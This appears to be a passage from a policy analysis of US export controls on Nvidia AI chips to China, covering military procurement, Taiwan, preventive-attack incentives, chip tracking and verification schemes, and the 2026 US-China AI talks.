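A request for chips does not prove that anyone delivered them. The records therefore don't fully support Costello's claim that the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the Chinese military (Thubron, *China's military obtained Nvidia chips despite US export controls, report claims*). The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* (2026) found that at least 23 Chinese companies on Nvidia's list of partners had won contracts from military-linked buyers since 2022. The average contract was worth about $250,000. Not all of the contracts involved Nvidia products, and a company that wins a contract may not deliver the goods.

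Notices of completed purchases are better evidence. CNA's *Chinese university bought advanced Nvidia chips despite US curbs* cites two notices from Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does defence research and is blacklisted by the US. Its cybersecurity school bought two H200s in September 2026, and its management school bought two more in October for $131,200. That is $65,600 per chip, more than twice the price in the bulk orders of late 2025, though the total may include other equipment. Reuters found that a PLA medical university had asked for eight Nvidia chips in August.

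Nvidia's Jensen Huang has said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips, but the Trump administration's nominee to lead the National Security Agency told Congress that the PLA was "aggressively" seeking them, according to Perry World House. Procurement records support the nominee's claim that the PLA is interested in the chips and Nvidia's claim that the quantities are small. *Nvidia’s AI chips sought by Chinese labs with ties to military*, in The Straits Times, reports that seven military-linked universities wanted H200s. It quotes an Nvidia spokesperson who called it "silly" to think that the army would rely on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs". The Bloomberg review behind the article found no sign that the universities wanted large numbers.

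Military researchers could probably manage with Chinese chips, at some inconvenience. Tom's Hardware's *China's autonomous military combat drone powered by DeepSeek highlights Nvidia reliance* describes a Reuters search of patents, mostly from institutions that do military research. The search found 35 patents that mentioned Nvidia's A100 and 15 that mentioned Huawei's Ascend. The PLA clearly prefers Nvidia, but Huawei's annual output is far larger than the quantities in these tenders.

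### Whether armed forces need many chips

If each of the 540 requests had been for one eight-chip server, and suppliers had filled them all, the PLA would have received about 4,300 chips. Those chips would have provided less than 0.1% of China's estimated computing power. Controls can hardly stop such a small flow when smugglers bring in hundreds of thousands of chips a year.

Some uses also need only a few chips, or no advanced ones. A server with eight H20s has 768 gigabytes of memory, 96 per chip, which is enough to run DeepSeek-R1, whose 671 billion weights take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each. Thubron describes a cybersecurity unit that wanted A100 servers for Hashcat, a password-cracking program. Perry World House accepts that computer vision, which can help a drone recognise a target, often does not need advanced chips.

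But someone first has to train the model that runs on the server, and training V3, the model on which R1 is based, took about 2,000 chips. McFaul and Bresnick believe that commercial laboratories, rather than the government, develop China's most capable models. If so, controls that slow those laboratories also slow the army, which uses their finished models.

That delay is a matter of months by the earlier estimates, and its value depends partly on how quickly an army starts using new models. An expert quoted by The Cipher Brief thinks that a three-month gap can soon disappear if the other side is better at using AI in its operations. A few months' delay is also worth much more before a war next year than in a rivalry that lasts for decades. Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) argues in CFR's *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia’s H200 Chips to China* that military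 competition could peak before commercial competition. Many American military leaders believe that Xi wants to be able to invade Taiwan by 2027.

Some military uses require many chips. According to Perry World House, the PLA wants systems that combine data from many sensors and advise commanders, partly to compensate for inexperienced officers. Cyber operations could use thousands of AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. If one eight-chip server could run 50 agents, 100,000 agents would need 16,000 chips. Judging by the tenders, that is far more chips than the PLA appears to have, but they would provide only about 0.35% of China's computing power.

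A government at war could take chips from civilian data centres. In a crisis, the number of chips available to the army would therefore be closer to the national total than to what it bought in peacetime, and a cloud company's promise to keep its chips in civilian use would offer little protection. Giving the army priority also limits what export controls can achieve, because civilians would face shortages first, as they did in Soviet computing.

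The quality of AI agents may matter more than their number. In CSIS's war game *Red Kraken*, AI-driven cyberattacks disrupted the ports that American forces would need in a crisis. China aimed to gain time, and even a three-day disruption could matter while the United States decided how to respond and moved its forces. An attack on a few ports would probably need good agents more than a huge number of chips.

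The military case for refusing to sell chips is therefore strongest for models that China cannot yet build and for very large-scale use of AI, and weak for the small purchases that get most of the headlines.

### Taiwan

Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, the kind that do the calculating in AI systems, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*. Some analysts believe this gives the island a "silicon shield", because an attack would cut off chips that China and the rest of the world need. Critics of export controls worry that the controls weaken this shield. ICLE's *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* suggests that if China needed Taiwanese chips less, it might expect a war to hurt the United States more than itself.

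The controls have removed only part of China's dependence on Taiwan's chips, because the AI chip rules cover only the most advanced ones. Asia Times reports that China gets about one-third of its semiconductors from Taiwan. The pause in some TSMC deliveries after the November 2026 rule affected even smartphone chips, and it would reduce that dependence further if it lasted. Selling H200s would do little to restore it while Beijing keeps most of them out.

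A second claim is that a growing American lead gives China a motive to attack. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan’s Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, point out that the lead depends on TSMC's factories. Even chips from its new plant in Arizona have to go to Taiwan for packaging, the final stage of assembly. They do not expect the United States to become meaningfully independent of Taiwan before 2030. If Chinese leaders believed they could never catch up, they might want to cut off the American supply while that would do the most damage.

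Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue from incentives. They cite no Chinese plan or statement that links an attack on Taiwan to AI chips, and they acknowledge that it is debatable whether Xi thinks AGI is near. They also expect politics to remain the main influence on Beijing's decision.

Stopping Taiwan's production would also be a slow way for China to catch up. An attack could stop the American lead from growing, but American companies would keep the chips they already have. Suppose China has 4.6 million H100-equivalents, the United States has seven times as many, and American companies get no new chips. If Huawei added 700,000 a year, the top of the earlier range, China would need almost 40 years to catch up. If Huawei's output doubled every year, China would still need more than five years. These estimates ignore chips that wear out and factories outside Taiwan.

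The main reply to both claims comes from CFR, which argues that Beijing cares more about keeping unification possible than about chips. CFR expects that China would almost certainly attack if Taiwan formally declared independence, even though a war could cause a global depression. This view has better evidence, because the Communist Party has long staked its legitimacy on unification. Chips might still affect the timing, since a government that already wanted to act might choose an earlier date if it thought its position was getting worse, as Japan's leaders did in 1941.

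China also has options other than invasion. *Taiwan's chips power the global economy. China holds the leverage* warns that a sustained interruption of Taiwan's exports could devastate the world economy without any fighting. Beijing could end such an interruption if the harm became too great, so the silicon shield may deter an interruption less than it deters a full-scale war.

### Why a state might strike first

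A preventive attack is one a state makes now because it expects to be weaker later and doubts that its rival, once stronger, would keep its promises.

Burdette and Demelash, whose work RAND published, list four influences on the decision: the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, what it would cost, and how inevitable conflict seems. The newsletter Import AI quotes this list. A simple inequality combines the four. An attack pays if:

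*h* × *q* × *D* > *c*

*D* is the share of everything at stake that the state would lose if its rival got ahead and used the advantage against it. *h* is the chance that the rival would do so, and *q* is the chance that the attack would prevent it. *c* is the share that the state would lose by attacking, including through retaliation.

If *D* is 0.4 and both *h* and *q* are 0.5, an attack is worthwhile only if the attacker would lose less than 10% of what is at stake. It would lose far more in a war between nuclear powers. But a covert cyberattack that lost it 1% would be worthwhile even with only a one-in-ten chance of working. By this reasoning, sabotage is much more likely than war. A government that expected to lose everything otherwise might accept much greater losses from an attack.

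*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that such threats could keep the peace. If one state raced to build superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks), its rivals would be in danger whether that state lost control of the system or kept control and used it to dominate them. The rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished. If every state expected this, none would try to gain a monopoly. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already describes relations between the AI powers.

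The plan proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues depends on attacks being fairly easy. Spies could corrupt a model's training data, and hackers could damage a data centre's cooling or power supply. If those attacks failed, a state could bomb the data centre or threaten other targets. Burying a data centre to protect it would make construction take three to five times as long, and insiders could still sabotage it. Under the plan, states would agree in advance on what each step of escalation means and build data centres far from cities.

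This argument supports some controls on chip sales and counts against others. Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep chips from terrorists and small hostile states. But they also say that superpowers "will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities". If that is right, refusing chips to China to gain a decisive lead would invite sabotage.

The United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not attack it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists past acts of sabotage against the nuclear programmes of Nazi Germany, Iran and North Korea. The Allies were already at war with Germany, and Iran and North Korea were much weaker than the United States. These cases are therefore weak evidence of how two nuclear powers would treat each other.

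Michael Mazarr, a RAND researcher, thinks the threat is not believable. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and that there is no obvious point at which to attack. He also argues that each side would study the other's progress with near-paranoia, and that a mistake could start a war. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) likewise doubts that governments can observe a rival's progress reliably enough.

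Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge in many small, uneven steps that would give no country a sudden monopoly. He recommends mutual promises not to attack, better intelligence, and dispersed, well-defended data centres. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also puts resilience ahead of winning the race. Hendrycks and colleagues object to such defences because a rival could see them as preparation for a bid for monopoly. The two sides disagree mainly about how suddenly AI will shift power. Defences are reassuring if the shift is gradual, but look more threatening if a single breakthrough could decide the contest.

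### A growing gap and a rapid catch-up

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examines three scenarios and concludes that the probability of preventive war is low. It also finds that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. The leader is therefore the more likely attacker, although most of the debate about chip controls concerns a desperate follower.

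The inequality may explain this. A follower that attacks faces a stronger opponent, so its attack is less likely to work and may bring heavier retaliation. A leader with AGI might expect its new weapons or hacking tools to make an attack effective with few losses. The leader would also know what it stood to lose, while a follower would have to act on a forecast.

Refusing to sell chips raises the follower's *D* if it widens a gap that the follower thinks will be permanent. The leader's *D* rises if sales let the follower catch up suddenly and the leader fears what the follower will do next. Both dangers depend on a belief that AI will decide the balance of power. Burdette and Demelash argue that an attack is most likely when leaders expect explosive growth, decisive military advantages, rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first.

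Neither danger looks acute on current numbers. Even three million H200s would leave the United States well ahead in computing power, and actual sales have been far smaller. Mazarr says most reports find that Chinese experts do not expect to face a profound strategic disadvantage soon. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that building AGI would not automatically make a state dominant, because the state would still have to turn it into wealth and military power.

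Beliefs could change faster than the number of chips. The same CNAS report advises Washington to use a scenario exercise to rehearse when and how it might intervene against a Chinese AGI project. Chinese officials who read the recommendation could reasonably raise their estimate of *h*, even though an exercise is not a plan to attack.

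## Choosing the terms on which a rival gets access

A supplier can set terms on a rival's access instead of selling its chips freely or refusing to sell any. It can sell only older chips, limit the number, rent out computing power, track chips after delivery, or demand limits on AI in return. It can also combine these terms, as Washington did in January 2026 when it allowed sales of the H200 but not of newer chips, and capped the number sold.

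| Terms | Supplier's lead | Rival's trust | Can the supplier undo it? | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older generations only | Shrinks with every chip sold | Low, because the terms openly keep the rival behind | It can stop later sales but cannot recall chips | The rival trains frontier models on old chips bought in bulk |
| Cap tied to total computing power | Stays near a chosen ratio if the estimates are right | Mixed: the rule is clear, but the allowance shrinks as the rival builds its own chips | It can stop later sales but cannot recall chips | Chips turn up that the estimates missed |
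| Remote access | Shrinks while the rental lasts | Low, because access can end at any time | Yes, except for models already trained | Customers hide their identity or split large jobs |
| Location checks | Shrinks less through smuggling | Low if the rival suspects hidden controls | It can drop the checks but rarely recovers smuggled chips | Chips stop answering or answer too slowly |
| Access for verified limits on AI | Shrinks, but the rival restricts what it builds | High if both sides keep the bargain | It can withhold future chips | An undeclared data centre or training run |

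### Older chips and capped numbers

The Trump administration has mostly judged chips by their age. *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026) cites reports that the administration planned to sell chips about 18 months behind the newest. At the rate Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, Nvidia's chips roughly double in speed over that time, so a buyer can compensate by installing about twice as many of the older ones. That takes more electricity, but China has plenty.

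Age is also a poor guide to how much a chip helps the rival. The H200 is old by Nvidia's standards, but it has 32% more processing power than Huawei's 910C and 50% more memory bandwidth. Phillips-Robins and Tan would allow only chips that match what Chinese factories already mass-produce. American companies could then compete with Huawei, but China would not automatically benefit from faster American progress.

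They would also cap the number of chips sold so that the United States keeps about eight or nine times as much computing power as China. In April 2026 they put the ratio at between nine and 12. John Moolenaar wants sales to stop whenever the ratio falls below ten.

Suppose that China has 4.6 million H100-equivalents and the United States has ten times as many. Moolenaar's floor would allow no sales. A floor of eight to one would let China reach 5.75 million, so it could buy 1.15 million H200s. If smugglers had brought in 600,000 more H100-equivalents than analysts thought, which is within Epoch AI's range, the correct allowance would be less than half as large.

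A fixed ratio allows much larger sales when the supplier builds quickly. If American computing power doubled in a year and China added only the 900,000 H100-equivalents assumed earlier for a year without sales, the ratio would rise to almost 17. A floor of eight would then permit the sale of six million H200s, twice as many as in the largest sale considered so far. Letting the ratio fall back to eight would shorten the American lead by 3.5 to 5.5 months, according to the two formulas used earlier. This is a strong reason to tighten the rules over time, as Phillips-Robins and Tan recommend.

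The estimates behind any ratio are poor. The Trump administration thought Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while SemiAnalysis estimated about 800,000. Moolenaar wants the intelligence agencies to estimate the ratio every year. Phillips-Robins and Tan object that the agencies are not set up for this commercial work, and that one bad estimate would distort a year's orders and leave the extra chips in data centres for years. A cap also gives Beijing a reason to hide chips, because each chip analysts count reduces the number China may buy.

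### Renting and tracking

A supplier can end a rental, but the customer keeps any model it has already trained. The November rule applies to rentals only through licences for the chips. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives has passed, would let the Commerce Department require licences for remote access itself, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026).

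Customers can get round limits on renting by spreading a job over many data centres. About 15 data centres near the November rule's limit could match the peak speed of the 4,500 Blackwells that Moonshot may have used for Kimi K3, although slow links between the sites would make training harder.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes software that recognises AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic. The software was right 95% of the time in cooperative data centres. It does worse when customers spread training over several providers, and nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work.

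Location checks can expose smuggling by showing that a chip sold to Malaysia has left the country, but they cannot stop a licensed buyer in China from using its chips for weapons research. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, explains the best-developed method. A server sends the chip a coded challenge and measures how long the reply takes. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the round trip can take as little as three milliseconds for a chip 300 kilometres away, but takes at least 40 for one 4,000 kilometres away.

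A chip diverted from Europe to China would take tens of milliseconds longer to reply to a server in Europe. Belfield puts the difference at a few microseconds, which would be much harder to measure. A quick reply shows that the chip is near the server, unless someone has copied its secret key to another machine. A slow reply is weaker evidence that the chip has been moved, because a busy network can also cause it.

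The Chip Security Act would require some check of this kind for advanced chips sent abroad. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, and lets it choose among software, hardware and "periodic" audits of the buyer's site. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, points out that a company expecting an audit could move incriminating equipment first. Nuclear inspectors avoid this by arriving at random or at short notice.

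The act was close to becoming law in early December. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last congressional leader whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but it had not yet voted on this one. The package also includes the AI Overwatch Act, which covers Blackwell-class chips and remote access, and the Match Act, which covers chip-making machines. A year earlier, with White House support, Nvidia led a successful campaign to remove a similar measure from the defence bill.

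In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman quotes the Semiconductor Industry Association's description of the required mechanisms as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". He warns that the extra cost could drive customers to foreign suppliers, as the satellite rules did. But on 30 November Nvidia said it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for government audits. This weakens the argument that tracking is infeasible, though software that works when customers cooperate may not work against smugglers.

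Belfield also describes chips that need a regularly renewed electronic certificate to keep running. A supplier could cut off a buyer of these chips almost as easily as a renter. The chips would be hard to sell to China after the dispute over alleged backdoors in the H20.

### Access in return for limits

Under Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement, countries that make advanced chips would export them in large numbers only to countries that regulate frontier AI and let an international agency check that they do. Members would first give each chip a unique identifier and record transfers in a registry, which could begin with reports from six companies, including Nvidia and TSMC. They would then add random audits, build security features into the chips, and finally withhold chips from countries that stayed out. A country that broke the rules could regain access by complying again.

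The model for setting terms of access is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024), named after President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme, proposes a similar arrangement for AI. Member countries would regulate their own frontier AI, share the benefits with other countries and use their control of the chip supply to stop outsiders from undercutting the rules.

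Unlike in an ordinary sale, the rival restricts what it builds as well as paying money, so the supplier gets some safety in exchange for a narrower lead, as in the bargain Stafford and Trager modelled. Belfield concedes that the scheme would encourage smuggling and that some countries would resent it as unfair, a common complaint about the nuclear treaty. He also expects the agency to start without China, because the United States fears spying and China is angry about the chip controls. The agreement would therefore work much like the present controls at first, but it would give China a way to get the chips.

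Checking compliance is the hardest part. Ansari classifies 20 technical mechanisms by how close they are to use, and finds that the ones most necessary for a treaty are the least developed. One example is a chip that counts its own calculations and reports the total. In one design, the extra circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100, but nobody has built a working prototype. According to research Ansari cites, the mechanism would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely enough. If work began in January 2027, it would be ready between mid-2032 and early 2035.

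Electricity use can already reveal a large data centre, but it cannot show whether the centre is training AI or running a climate simulation. An agreement in the next few years would therefore have to rely mostly on inspections, company records and spying. Inspections may take a long time to negotiate. The International Atomic Energy Agency was founded in 1957, but its members did not agree on a model for inspections until the early 1970s.

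### Whether to hold chips back until there is a deal

A rival should accept limits on its AI in return for chips if:

*t* × *G* > *L*

*G* is what the rival gains from the chips, *L* is what it loses from the limits, and *t* is its estimate of the chance that the supplier will keep the agreement.

Supporters of controls concentrate on *G*. They argue that an offer of chips is worth nothing to China if it can already buy as many American chips as it wants. The United States should therefore, in their view, give up its advantage only as part of an agreement. They add that the controls have already damaged relations and that lifting them now would not repair the damage.

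Critics focus on *t*. Washington did not impose the controls to obtain a mutual pause in AI development, so Beijing has little reason to think accepting limits would bring the chips back. They also think lost trust can be rebuilt. Chinese and American troops fought each other in Korea in the early 1950s, yet the United States granted China permanent normal trade relations in 2000.

If *G* is 100, *L* is 50 and *t* is 0.6, the offer is worth 60 to the rival, so it accepts. If tighter controls raise *G* to 120 but lower *t* to 0.4, the offer is worth only 48, so the rival refuses. These numbers are invented. Both sides can be right about the direction of the effects and still disagree about the result, because it depends on how large each effect is, and nobody has measured either for China.

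Chips may also be weak leverage because Beijing does not want to depend on them. Chinese companies value them more than Beijing does, but Beijing's view matters more in a negotiation.

The United States does not control China's access alone. Park (2026) argues in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* that the United States cannot slow China substantially without countries such as Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, whose companies make memory and chip-making machines. Those companies also lose Chinese customers under export controls. If these countries sold what Washington withheld, China would gain less from a deal with Washington.

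### The talks of September and November 2026

After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). When the leaders met in Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the leaders had agreed to make good use of the AI dialogue and jointly prevent misuse, The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026) reports.

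In a speech on 10 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described what he expected from the next meeting, in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the two sides would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. They had already agreed to warn each other directly of serious incidents. On 16 November, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to chips. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, but Xi and Trump met on 19 November as planned.

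The two governments described the result differently. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not take major military action by itself. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both his account and that of Xinhua, China's state news agency, in which Xi calls more generally for AI to remain under human control. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) also gives only the general statement. Bessent said the United States would still restrict sales of advanced chips.

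These talks are evidence against the strongest form of the critics' argument, that denying chips makes any cooperation on AI impossible. But sharing test methods and warnings requires little sacrifice from either side, and neither account mentions a limit on training runs or the number of chips. Even the warning channel was unfinished two days before the summit, when EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

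The talks provide even less support for the claim that controls bring China into negotiations, because neither government describes the talks as a trade of chips for limits. Chinese commentators cited by Asia Times (2026) gave the opposite explanation, that Washington wanted talks because it feared losing its lead. Both countries also had a trade truce to protect. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) quotes a consultant who thought the two governments might start with easier subjects, such as farm trade, to build trust. A proper test of the claim would be an American offer of chips in return for something China would be reluctant to give, such as inspections of its largest data centres.

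### Selling Blackwells in two or three years

During the Shenzhen summit, Trump told Fox News that he would let Nvidia sell its Blackwell chips to China in "two years or three years", once Nvidia had something better. The Straits Times' *Trump suggests US can sell Blackwell chips to China in future* adds that he expected the chips to be obsolete within another year. By 30 November he had ruled out Chinese access to Blackwells, according to Times of Oman's *Trump praises Nvidia CEO Huang, rules out China getting Blackwell chips* (2026). The statements are compatible if he meant that China could not have the chips yet, but they give a Chinese company little basis for planning a data centre.

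Trump leaves office in January 2029, two months after the earlier date he mentioned, so his successor might make the decision. The AI Overwatch Act, as Eastland describes it, would block sales of Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months, or until about mid-2028 if it becomes law in December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a revised version that would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips, so the length of the ban depends on the final wording.

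Trump's condition is that Nvidia should have a better chip, which is easy to meet because Nvidia already sells Vera Rubin. Phillips-Robins and Tan's condition depends on what Chinese companies can make in quantity by 2028. If Huawei's best widely available chip in late 2028 is only slightly better than the H200, a Blackwell will still be too good to sell under their rule.

How much a sale shortens the American lead depends on the number of chips sold and on how much computing power China has at the time. One million B300s provide about 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Adding them to China's current 4.6 million would shorten the lead by two to three months. If China had 10 million by late 2028, the same sale then would shorten it by one to two months. Waiting reduces the harm only if China's total keeps growing. China's gain in running models could be much larger, because one GB300 does the work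 of eight H200s on Epoch AI's index.

Before setting a number, officials would need to know how many Blackwells China already has. Vedomosti's *Трамп: Nvidia выпустит два чипа мощнее Blackwell* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report of Blackwells in Chinese data centres linked to Megaspeed, a Singapore company, and a CBS News investigation which found that Nvidia sold its most advanced chips to at least two American companies under Chinese control. Location checks would help with chips that leave the country they were sold to but would not reveal that a Chinese company controls the buyer.

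Officials would also need to know whether Beijing, which kept out most H200s, would let Blackwells in. It might relax its import limits for a chip Huawei cannot match, or tighten them to protect Huawei's next chip.

The sale would need an absolute limit on the number of chips, because case-by-case review has not kept the number approved small. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, although none had shipped. If each was equivalent to an H200, they would have raised China's present total by 19%. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

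A better offer would promise a fixed number of Blackwell chips in 2028 if Beijing accepted a condition such as inspections of the data centres that received them. Congress could write the offer into law, which would make it more believable than a president's remark. Beijing would then have a reason to cooperate during the next two years, and Washington could withhold later batches if Beijing did not. Trump's version would give China the chips once Nvidia had a better product, whatever Beijing did in the meantime.
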